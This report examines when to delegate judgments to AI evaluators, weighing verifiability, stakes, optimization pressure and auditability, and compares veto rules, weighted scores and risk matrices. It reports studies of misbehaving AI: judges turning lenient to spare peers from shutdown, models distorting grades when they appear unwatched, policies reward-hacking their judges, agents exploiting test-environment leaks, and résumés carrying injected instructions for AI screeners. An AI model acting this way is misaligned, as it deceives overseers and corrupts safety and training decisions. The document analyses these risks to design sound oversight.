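# Veto rules and weighted scores for deciding which judgments to delegate to AI evaluators

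## The decision to be made and the four criteria

An AI evaluator, or judge, is an AI model that grades, ranks or approves the output of another system. Most AI evaluators are large language models (LLMs), and researchers call using them this way "LLM-as-a-judge". The evaluator receives a piece of work and instructions for assessing it, then returns a verdict. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the verdict may be a numerical score, a label, a ranking, a preference between two items or a rationale in ordinary language. Organisations use AI evaluators mainly because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because a model can apply the same criteria to many thousands of outputs.

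The consequences of a verdict depend on how it is used. A grade may only inform a report that compares two chatbots, while a ranking may decide which of several drafts a customer sees. A code change or job application may go forward only if the evaluator approves it. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase, so the evaluator's mistakes shape how the next version of the model behaves.

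An organisation that acts on such verdicts has handed over part of a decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that screen job applicants, treats this as ordinary managerial delegation, in which a delegate should do the task competently and stay within its authority. For example, an ordinary recruiter may only assess a candidate, while a human resources administrator may also waive a requirement. An AI screener could read every résumé accurately and still exceed its authority by excusing a missing qualification.

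### Three possible decisions

The organisation has three options for each kind of judgment. It can delegate, so that the evaluator's verdict takes effect without a person deciding the case. It can delegate with human review, so that a person confirms or overturns the evaluator's verdict before it takes effect. Or it can keep the judgment with people, who may use AI tools to search and summarise but reach the verdict themselves. Spot checks on verdicts that have already taken effect do not count as human review, because no person decided those cases.

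Anthropic used something close to the middle option in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's models. An agent based on Claude, Anthropic's own model, produced thousands of simulated interactions, and researchers assessed them using Claude-generated summaries and manual review. How much protection this gives depends on what people read, because someone who reads only the summary is relying on the evaluator's account of the evidence.

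*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of delegated audit judgment, argues that human review is valuable because it is independent. That independence is easy to lose. In hiring, for example, the screening system influences which applications get attention even where recruiters keep formal authority over the decision. Adding a second AI reviewer may not help, because two LLM agents that review each other may converge by deference, which the record will then show as agreement. The study does propose using AI where human independence is weakest, such as when a client threatens an auditor's fees or offers the auditor a job. An AI agent would handle the contested judgment and report the inducement, while the human would still decide on the evidence.

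Organisations often adopt one of these arrangements without deliberately choosing it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading when they design a test. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance also recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It mostly concerns tests of capability and excludes adversarial safety testing, so it applies to the riskiest judgments only by extension.

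### Why average accuracy is not enough

One way to choose among the three options is to measure how often the evaluator agrees with human experts and delegate if the rate is high enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but reliability varied substantially with the task, the rubric and the model.

But an average hides where the errors fall. Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 safety-test transcripts, of which 100 show dangerous behaviour, and passes all of them. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, but it has caught none of the dangerous behaviour. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes this using a catch rate, the share of errors that the judge detects, which varies from one region of the work to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam.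 Its scores for style and language were close to the human committee's, but it was far too generous on legal substance. GPT-4o is an old model by now and this was a single exam, but anyone who had validated the judge on style alone would have missed its leniency on substance.

Errors of that sort come from limited skill. A misaligned evaluator, one whose behaviour serves ends its users did not set, may also make errors that depend on the consequences of its verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Context Over Content*. They gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and each of the others added a sentence saying that low scores would cause the judged model's retraining, that low scores would cause its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users. The added sentences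 mostly made the judges more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that DeepSeek-R1 flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent.

Chance may account for part of that peak, because DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge the researchers ran with random sampling. The other two judges ran without it and still flagged between 4 and 7.3 percentage points fewer of the comparable responses. These results don't show that the judges planned to protect other models. Even the promise of deployment usually made them more lenient, though it ought to make a careful judge stricter. Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict. An organisation should worry more that a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so reading the judge's explanations would not have exposed the bias. All three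 judges are older open models, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports behaviour that looks more deliberate. It tested eight models and found that all of them sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to, for example by introducing errors into their responses. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes cases from this line of research in which a model assigned to grade its peers did so accurately when it appeared to believe that people were watching, and distorted the scores when it did not. These scenarios were constructed, so they are weak evidence of how often a deployed judge would do the same. But they do undermine the usual method of validation, which is to observe the judge, because a judge that behaves well only when observed would pass.

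Developers already face a version of the problem. In its February 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it. Anthropic judged the risk not significant, partly because it thought dangerous and coherent misaligned goals were unlikely in models trained by its current methods. By September 2026 it had become less confident about alignment in general and rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

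*Low-stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a setting in which average performance would be enough. A situation is low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change expected utility, k the delay before the system can learn from its decisions, and T the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, to at most the order of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. However, the bound is informative only while ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano acknowledges that the proof does not strictly cover neural networks,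 but he expects a similar result for them on heuristic grounds.

Many judgments fit this description reasonably well, such as sorting support tickets when someone reviews the error rate every week. Approving the release of a powerful model does not fit, because one wrong approval can cause harm before there are enough approvals to average over.

### The four criteria

Verifiability is how reliably and easily someone can detect a wrong verdict before it takes effect. If an evaluator judges that a program sorts lists correctly, running the program on a few hundred lists will expose most mistakes within seconds. There is no comparable test for a verdict that an essay is profound.

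Stakes are how much harm a wrong verdict causes when it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. If an evaluator wrongly passes a draft email, the author spends a minute editing it. The same mistake does far more harm when approval sends the email to every customer.

Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training favours outputs that win the evaluator's approval. Job applicants can already apply some by embedding instructions to AI screeners in their résumés, as *Can AI Judge You?* notes. Training can apply much more, because it generates outputs in bulk and reinforces the ones that score well, including those that score well by mistake. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites earlier work in which persuasive cues, such as an appeal to majority opinion, raised judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions. Such a flaw may do little harm when people submit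 work without adapting to it, but training reinforces outputs that exploit it.

Auditability is how far someone independent of the evaluator can reconstruct and re-examine past verdicts. An outsider can reopen a disputed case a year later if the log holds the input, the instructions, the model version and the verdict, but not if it holds only final scores. Independence matters as much as the log. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the evaluators in that assessment came mostly from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Auditability differs from verifiability in timing, because an audit finds a wrong verdict after it has taken effect, when the organisation can correct the process but perhaps not the damage.

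### From a list to a rule

These four criteria are a selection from a longer set of considerations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, lists eleven characteristics of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the task needs) and subjectivity. Stakes, as defined above, combine criticality and reversibility. Auditability is not on the list, but the paper requires it elsewhere in its framework. Optimization pressure is not on the list either, although the paper discusses reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its reward to score well while defeating the designers' intent. This omission is understandable for ordinary tasks, where nothing adapts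 to the delegate's weaknesses, but it would be a serious gap when the delegate is a judge.

A list of criteria leaves open how to combine them. Two managers can agree on every criterion and every score and still disagree about whether to delegate a judgment that is easy to check but disastrous to get wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* combines considerations in two ways. When breaking a task into parts, it makes precise verification a binding condition, so a part that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify must be broken down further before anyone delegates it. For choosing among delegates, it recommends trading off objectives and seeking Pareto optimality, which holds when no available option is better on one objective without being worse on another. That test often fails to settle whether to delegate at all, because if the AI evaluator is cheaper and human judgment is safer, both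 options are Pareto optimal.

Other papers come closer to a rule. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that AI ratings may replace human ones where the stakes are low and what is being measured is well defined, and that human oversight is most needed in areas such as safety assessment. It leaves open what to do in cases between these two. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams in which people and AI share work, rates each task on its structure, its verifiability, the consequence of error and the AI's demonstrated capability. A table then converts the ratings into a level of autonomy, ranging from independent work within set limits, through human review before delivery, to tasks closed to AI. Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates and leaves empirical validation to future work.

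### Five cases and the families of rules

This report compares rules by applying them to the same five cases. Each case has a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Higher scores always favour delegation, so high stakes and strong optimization pressure get low scores. The scores are invented for illustration, and a real organisation might defend quite different ones.

| Case | Verifiability | Stakes | Optimization pressure | Auditability |
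|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking formal proofs before the release of safety-critical code | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2. Ranking chat replies by style for an internal dashboard | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3. Grading unit-tested code as the training reward of a small research model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4. Sorting customer complaints | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5. Clearing a new model's safety-test transcripts before release | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

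In case 1 a conventional proof-checking program can confirm or refute every verdict, but a flaw that slips through ends up in code on which lives may depend. In case 2 a wrong ranking is hard to prove because style is a matter of taste, but very little happens if the dashboard is wrong. Case 3 is difficult almost entirely because of the pressure from the training process, which pushes towards whatever the evaluator rewards. Unit tests, small automatic checks of whether code does what it should, catch most bad grades, and the research model is cheap to retrain. Case 4 is mediocre on all four criteria. In case 5 a wrong clearance may release a dangerous model, and there is no simple test for whether a transcript that looks harmless really is.

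The rules for turning such scores into a decision fall into a few families. A two-dimensional matrix places two criteria on its axes and assigns a decision to each cell. A veto rule forbids delegation when any criterion falls below its floor, the lowest favourable score the rule accepts on that criterion, whatever the other scores. Lexical orderings compare options on the most important criterion first and turn to the next only to break ties. A weighted score multiplies each favourable score by a weight, adds the results and permits delegation if the total reaches an admission threshold. This rule is compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Products multiply the scores together, so a single score near zero sharply lowers the result. An expected-loss rule multiplies the estimated probability of an undetected wrong verdict by the loss it would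 cause, and compares the result with the cost of having people review or decide the case.

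## Measuring the criteria and testing whether they are independent

The scores for the five cases are invented, so an organisation that applies a rule to its own judgments needs a way to get real ones. It also needs to know whether it can rate each criterion independently of the others, as any rule that uses separate scores assumes. Experiments on AI judges give good reason to doubt this assumption, especially for verifiability and optimization pressure.

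### Turning each criterion into a number

People can measure verifiability by mixing work with known flaws, say 200 pieces, into the normal flow and running the judge and any later check as usual. If the judge wrongly passes 50 pieces and the later check stops 40 of those, verifiability is 40/50, or 0.8. The sample has to be large, because a check that stops all of 100 wrong verdicts could still have a true miss rate of about 3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). That is a high rate if a single miss can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

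A catch rate should also be reported with the share of correct answers the judge accepts, because a judge that rejects everything catches every error. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of correct answers, then counted the wrong answers it accepted. In that experiment, as in most of those below, the judge worked alone, so the catch rate measures the judge's performance and not that of a later check on its verdicts. The results are still relevant to verifiability, because that check is often another model with similar weaknesses.

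Stakes are harder to measure, because experiments on judges count errors but don't estimate the losses they cause. The people who would bear the loss have to list the possible outcomes of one wrong verdict, estimate the probability and cost of each (including the cost of undoing it), multiply each probability by its cost, and add up the results. Suppose a wrongly approved customer email has a 95 per cent chance of costing €50 to correct and a 5 per cent chance of costing €20,000. The expected loss per wrong verdict is about €1,050. To convert this loss into a score where higher values favour delegation, the organisation can use a logarithmic scale, such as one where €10 scores 1 and €10 million scores 0. The email then scores 0.66. The scale compresses large differences, so a judgment that scores 0.33 is about a hundred times as costly to get wrong as the email.

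Errors by the same judge also differ in how much loss they cause, so a single average may mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract clause with both an unlawful 36-month term and a stray semicolon. An AI agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for missing the semicolon.

For optimization pressure, an organisation can log training steps, the number of candidates it samples for each task, or the number of edits an optimiser makes to a prompt. These come in different units. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares them using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a system's outputs have moved from those of the original system. If π₀ is the original system and π the optimised one, the divergence, in nats, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over tasks x and the outputs y that the optimised system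 produces. When a system draws n candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.0 nats for the best of 400.

However, the distance a system has moved doesn't reliably show how much damage has been done. A system can move far in directions where the judge remains accurate, or move slightly and reach an error that was close by from the start. Distance is especially hard to interpret for prompts, because one added line can change behaviour more than a page of text does. A pressure score is therefore best read as a measure of how hard the system has searched, since how much error it will find also depends on the judge.

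To measure auditability, an independent reviewer takes a random sample of past verdicts and tries to reach each one again from the log without seeing what the judge decided. The score is the share of verdicts the reviewer can reconstruct. A failure may mean that the log is incomplete. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on human-rights cases and were billed for roughly 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of internal reasoning per case. The provider never returned that reasoning, and the summary of it was empty in up to half of the cases, depending on the prompt. The log of a judge running on the same service would presumably lack this reasoning too.

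Reviewers may also fail to reconstruct a verdict because competent people disagree about the same evidence. In *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three people graded each of 45 exam solutions without seeing one another's marks. The highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. No log could make such verdicts fully reconstructible, so the organisation should have two people review the same sample and treat their agreement as the upper limit on reconstructibility.

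### How far catch rates fall under training

Three controlled experiments trained models against a fixed judge and tracked the judge's errors. All three used mathematics, where an answer key shows which verdicts are wrong.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge's verdict was the only measure of correctness in the reward, and the researchers used the answer key only for evaluation. During training, the reward kept rising, but the model's real accuracy rose and then fell. The judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a still weaker judge failed faster. An organisation without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

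Wang measured the size of the effect on grade-school arithmetic problems, using two small Qwen2.5 models as policies (the models in training) and eight judges, combined into 12 pairings. The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller policy, which solved 33 per cent of held-out problems before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
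|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74% | 14% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 24% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 57% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55% | 1% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 9% | 11% |

Under the OLMo-2 1B judge, the policy ended up solving almost no problems, while the judge accepted nearly all of its answers. Across the 12 pairings, no policy's average accuracy ever rose by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with direct rewards.

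A catch rate measured before training gives some information about how a judge will perform afterwards, but it is a poor substitute for measuring again. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start generally ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). However, three judges that started with catch rates of 72 to 74 per cent finished at 11, 14 and 24 per cent.

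Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly a policy comes to exploit its judge. Kenton and colleagues hold that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, so the gap between the two is what matters. Wang tested this with two comparisons between judge-policy pairings, both chosen in advance, and found the opposite of what the gap predicts. In one comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. However, all but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as their policies, and the smaller one solved problems about as well as its policy did, so the experiment barely tests the case of a judge weaker than its policy. With only 12 pairings, Wang also could not formally separate the competing explanations.

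The same experiment shows why KL divergence alone is a weak pressure score. The 3B Qwen judge had lost 30 per cent of its original catch rate by the time the small policy's KL divergence reached 5.0 to 7.3 nats. The 7B judge, paired with the larger policy, lost that much only at 13.5 to 15.8 nats. Wang's models were very small by current standards, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. The percentages may therefore not apply to stronger judges.

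The judge's error rate does not even determine which of its flaws a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, first measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer, planting each kind on 471 problems. They then measured how often the policy produced each kind before training. Multiplying the two rates by the number of responses in a training step gives what they call exposure:

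exposure = responses per step × rate at which the policy produces the flaw × rate at which the judge accepts it

If a flaw appears in 4 per cent of responses and the judge misses it 60 per cent of the time, a step with 256 responses produces about six undeserved rewards. Of the 36 main training runs by Lyu and colleagues, 12 ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the first flaw to take over was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of those runs was it also the flaw the judge accepted most often, and in only 2 was it the one the policy produced most often. The time until exploitation fell roughly in proportion as exposure rose.

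Conventional accuracy was a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit a judge. One judge scored 97.9 per cent on an accuracy test, but policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. They exploited its base model, which scored 93.3 per cent, in one. Task difficulty also mattered, since none of the 12 runs on easy problems ended in exploitation. Dishonest answers bring little extra advantage when most honest answers already earn a reward.

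These runs don't show how often exploitation arises by itself. The policy almost never produced the flaws naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers taught it to do so beforehand. In three control runs where the policy wasn't taught the flaws, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiment does show that the risk depends on both the judge and the policy, so rating verifiability by studying the judge alone leaves out the policy's effect.

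### Reports from single teams

Wahi's field report comes from months of running automated prompt optimisers on legal and code-review work. Its advantage is that it describes production systems, but it has a single author, and its pass rates come from single runs without the controls of the laboratory studies.

In one suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, agents that exploited a weakness in the test environment scored 100 per cent, while the same system scored 68.1 per cent in a clean environment. Across six suites, exploited runs always reached 100 per cent, while clean scores ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 per cent. These agents exploited the test environment and did not need to persuade the judge. This matters for judgments that look safe because a mechanical test backs them, as in case 3, where unit tests support the reward. In another suite the weakness was in the judge itself, and the pass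 rate for the agents' stated reasons rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent while their precision in finding defects did not change.

Wahi discovered the leak by accident. One of the 47 cases had a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce, and the runs that exploited the leak passed it. The team now plants such a case in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method requires one extra case per suite and, unlike ordinary planted errors, tests whether the measurement itself is sound.

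The report also describes tuning a code-quality judge until it matched the reference scores on 80 per cent of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54 items, the judge matched 51.9 per cent. Wahi plausibly attributes the drop to overfitting, but engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated on their scores had scored the other 39. If the 15 are the tuning subset, as the description suggests, the judge matched 12 of 15 human scores and 16 of 39 model-made ones. The drop may therefore reflect overfitting, the difference between human and model-made scores, or both.

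The gains from tuning a judge can carry over to new items. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that tuning a judge for research agents with 20 annotated examples raised its agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86 on 10 unseen examples, though 10 are too few to settle much. Even a real gain may fade when the work changes. *PromptOps* (2026) compared twelve ways of tuning a judge and found that the improvement shrank for all twelve right after the mix of material shifted. Some runs fell below the untuned judge, and further tuning recovered part of the loss. That test involved no attempts to fool the judge, so a verifiability score can go out of date even without them.

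### Judging work by models instead of people

BenGER shows another way a rating can fail to transfer. Nagl and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could replace a human reviewer, using the mark from each exam task's author as the reference. They compared how far the judge and each of five human reviewers were from that mark. The judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions, with a score of 0.60, but failed on model-written ones, with a score of 0.00.

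All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tested did worse on the model-written solutions. The sample is too small to establish the result statistically. With five reviewers, the score can only move in steps of 0.20, and the 95 per cent interval for the main judge runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The difference appeared even though nobody had optimised the solutions against the judge. An organisation that validates a judge on human work and then uses it on the output of AI systems should not assume that the validation score still holds.

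### Measuring verifiability under pressure

In all three training experiments, verifiability measured without pressure would have overstated verifiability under pressure. A rule should use the catch rate at the level of pressure the judge will actually face. With the rate measured without pressure, a weighted sum will include protection that training may since have removed, and an expected-loss calculation will set the limit on acceptable stakes too high.

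The organisation can get a better figure from a pilot. It trains or selects against a copy of the judge for as long as the real process will run, then uses people or an answer key to find which of the judge's verdicts on late outputs were wrong. These test items must never be used in the training or selection itself. Where no reliable answer exists, the closest task that has one can give a rough estimate. Case 3's verifiability score of 0.9, for example, should come from code written near the end of training, because code from the untrained model is a poor guide to what the tests will miss later.

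The catch rate has to be measured again after each repair, because fixing the flaws that a pilot reveals does not make the old score valid again. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that had dominated two of their runs, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The pattern has exceptions. One of the seven judges in that study accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no policy exploited it. A proof checker like the one in case 1 should be similarly hard to exploit if the environment around it is sound. Kenton and colleagues also kept their judge's performance stable for much longer by training a critic to argue against each answer, although they had to restrict the critic to stop it from exploiting the judge too. So the two criteria can be rated separately when the check leaves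 almost nothing to exploit or when there is little selection. Those conditions are least likely to hold when a language model supplies the training reward.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

An organisation may hope to compensate for a weak judge by having a second model audit it. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail on the same cases:

probability that both miss an error = probability that the judge misses it × probability that the auditor misses it, given that the judge did

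If the judge and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If the auditor instead misses 60 per cent of the errors that the judge missed, 6 per cent get past both, even though the auditor still misses 10 per cent of errors overall.

Raina and colleagues found signs of such overlap in models from three developers. Three law students and three AI judges rated GPT-5.4's reasoning on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges agreed with one another more than the students did on how thoroughly the model had covered each legal step. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. Each AI judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

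The contrast is smaller than it looks. The students gave nearly everything high marks, which lowers alpha, but their marks were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. The AI judges agreed with one another no better than the students did on conciseness, and both groups ranked the three prompts in the same order. Still, Raina and colleagues show that agreement between AI judges can't stand in for agreement with people, even when the judges come from competing companies.

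Wang tested the overlap more directly by giving a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The Llama judge's catch rate barely changed on answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, but it fell by 7 to 36 per cent on those that had fooled the two larger ones, though correct answers misread as wrong inflate some of these figures. A judge from another family therefore caught many of the errors, but it was a weaker safeguard than its normal catch rate suggests. The right test of an AI auditor is how many errors it finds among those the judge has already passed, as in Wang's experiment.

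### Who should supply the ratings

A judge that rates its own cases influences how much authority it gets, so the ratings should come from elsewhere, even though it would be convenient to use the judge, which reads every case anyway. A judge that is merely unskilled will make mistakes in both directions, but a misaligned one has a reason to describe its verdicts as low in stakes and easy to check. The rule cannot correct this bias because it takes the scores as given, so even a very strict floor is useless if the judge supplies the scores that are checked against it.

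Some judges grew more lenient when told what would happen to the model they were judging, and their written reasoning showed no trace of this influence. A judge's rating of its own fitness for delegation also has consequences, so it could shift in the same way, even without a sinister motive.

The people responsible should therefore take each rating from a source the judge does not control. They should measure the catch rate with planted errors, assess the pressure from training and sampling logs, have those who would bear the loss estimate the stakes, and have an outside reviewer reconstruct past verdicts. AI tools can still do much of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations in Wang's study, under Wang's direction, and the conflict of interest was small because none of the judges under test was a Claude model. The planted errors should stay secret from the judge and from other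 models in its family, because a judge that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

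## Two-dimensional risk matrices

A two-dimensional matrix uses only two of the four criteria, and anyone can read the decision off the grid. Risk managers have long used such grids, usually with the probability of a harmful event on one axis and its severity on the other. Researchers have worked out how these grids fail, and most of the failures also apply to decisions about AI evaluators.

### Building a matrix

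The first step is to choose the two criteria. Verifiability and stakes are the natural pair for AI evaluators because stakes correspond to severity, and one minus the verifiability score is the probability that a wrong verdict goes undetected. This grid leaves out how often the evaluator is wrong. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, warns against pairing two factors that always rise and fall together, since the second adds no information.

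The organisation then divides each criterion into bands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands in words (such as "remote"), in rough quantities (once a year on one site) or in exact numerical ranges. Numerical bands suit AI evaluators best, because people can measure a catch rate but may disagree about what "fairly verifiable" means. Scores near a boundary are still hard to place. With a sample of 50 wrong verdicts, a measured catch rate of 0.8 is consistent with a true rate from 0.67 to 0.89. If the boundary is at 0.75, the judgment's band depends partly on luck.

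Finally, someone assigns a decision to each cell: delegate, delegate with human review, or keep the judgment with people. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) say in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that this must happen before any particular risk is placed on the grid. Otherwise, a manager who already wants to automate a task can choose decisions that favor automating it.

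In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) argues that the seriousness of a risk depends not only on probability and outcome but also on how much the decision-maker wants to avoid the outcome. The contents of the cells express that preference, so Wall considers them meaningless unless they come from the decision-maker. For an AI evaluator, whoever is accountable for the losses should therefore fill in the cells, even if an analyst supplies the ratings.

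### The MIT CISR matrix and One New Zealand's exception

One example is the AI Decision Matrix in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR). One axis is ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer. The other is risk, which covers the consequences of a wrong decision and how hard they are to reverse. The briefing illustrates the four cells with One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

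| Cell | Ambiguity | Risk | Approach | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, while a human process owner monitors patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Automate within set limits, while people manage exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI produces options, and people judge them | Drafting campaign ideas |
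| Strategic | High | High | People lead, and AI analyses and recommends | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

Risk in this matrix is close to stakes, but ambiguity is not quite the opposite of verifiability. A program either contains a particular security flaw or it doesn't, but if an evaluator wrongly concludes that it doesn't, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. An organisation that borrows the matrix for AI evaluators should therefore replace ambiguity with a measured catch rate for wrong verdicts.

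One NZ's leaders also set a non-negotiable constraint that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. They use it to decide which customer interactions to automate and which need a person in the loop. The grid alone might not have protected prices, because a price is usually unambiguous and one wrong quote may cost little, so quoting a price would look routine. The constraint works as a veto because no rating on either axis can override it.

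MIT CISR developed the matrix from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Interviews can show how executives sort their decisions and which limits they regard as absolute, and can reveal rules a theorist might miss, such as the one about prices. But the researchers didn't compare companies using the matrix with others or count errors, so the interviews can't show that those companies make fewer mistakes. The executives also had reason to present their own programmes favourably, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. The briefing's claim that companies which get this right will move faster and reduce risk is explicitly a prediction.

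### Cox's criticisms and the replies

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). His first complaint is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent, partly because it puts very different risks in the same category. Talbot replies in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017) that this rarely matters in practice, because a risk among the ten worst needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth.

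The reply is largely right for delegation, because the organisation needs one of three decisions for each judgment, not a complete ranking. But a wide band can still include very different stakes. If the top band starts at €100,000, a judgment that could cost €10 million gets the same decision as one that could cost €100,000.

Cox's second complaint, that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, is more serious. Suppose a grid has the probability of missing a wrong verdict on one axis and the loss on the other, both scaled from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. The organisation leaves judgments in the worst cell to people, requires human review of those in the two middle cells and delegates the rest.

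| Judgment | Miss probability | Loss | Product | Cell | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | Worst | Keep with people |
| B | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Middle | Human review |

Judgment B has almost twice the expected loss of judgment A but gets the weaker safeguard. Finer bands make such reversals smaller but don't eliminate them. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains that they remain because points with the same product of probability and loss lie on a curve, which can never coincide with the straight horizontal and vertical edges of the cells.

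How often these reversals occur depends on how the cases are spread over the grid. If miss probability and loss are independent and evenly spread, this 2×2 grid would reverse about 2 per cent of comparisons between a case in the worst cell and one in a middle cell, and about 17 per cent of comparisons between a case in a middle cell and one in the best cell. A matrix with those error rates is crude but still much better than guessing.

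Reversals also occur in established standards. Krisper recounts an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the frequent leak would get a medium rating and the weekly leak a high one, even though the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

The errors become much worse when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that the most harmful events are also the least likely. Vatanpour and colleagues restate Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and both axes are again cut at 0.5. A case with severity 0.3 has frequency 0.45, so its product is 0.135 and it falls in the lowest cell. A case with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so its product is 0.09, but it falls in a middle cell. Every middle-rated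 case on this line has a product below 0.125, and every low-rated case has one between 0.125 and 0.141. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low-rated and middle-rated cases in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would rank half of them correctly.

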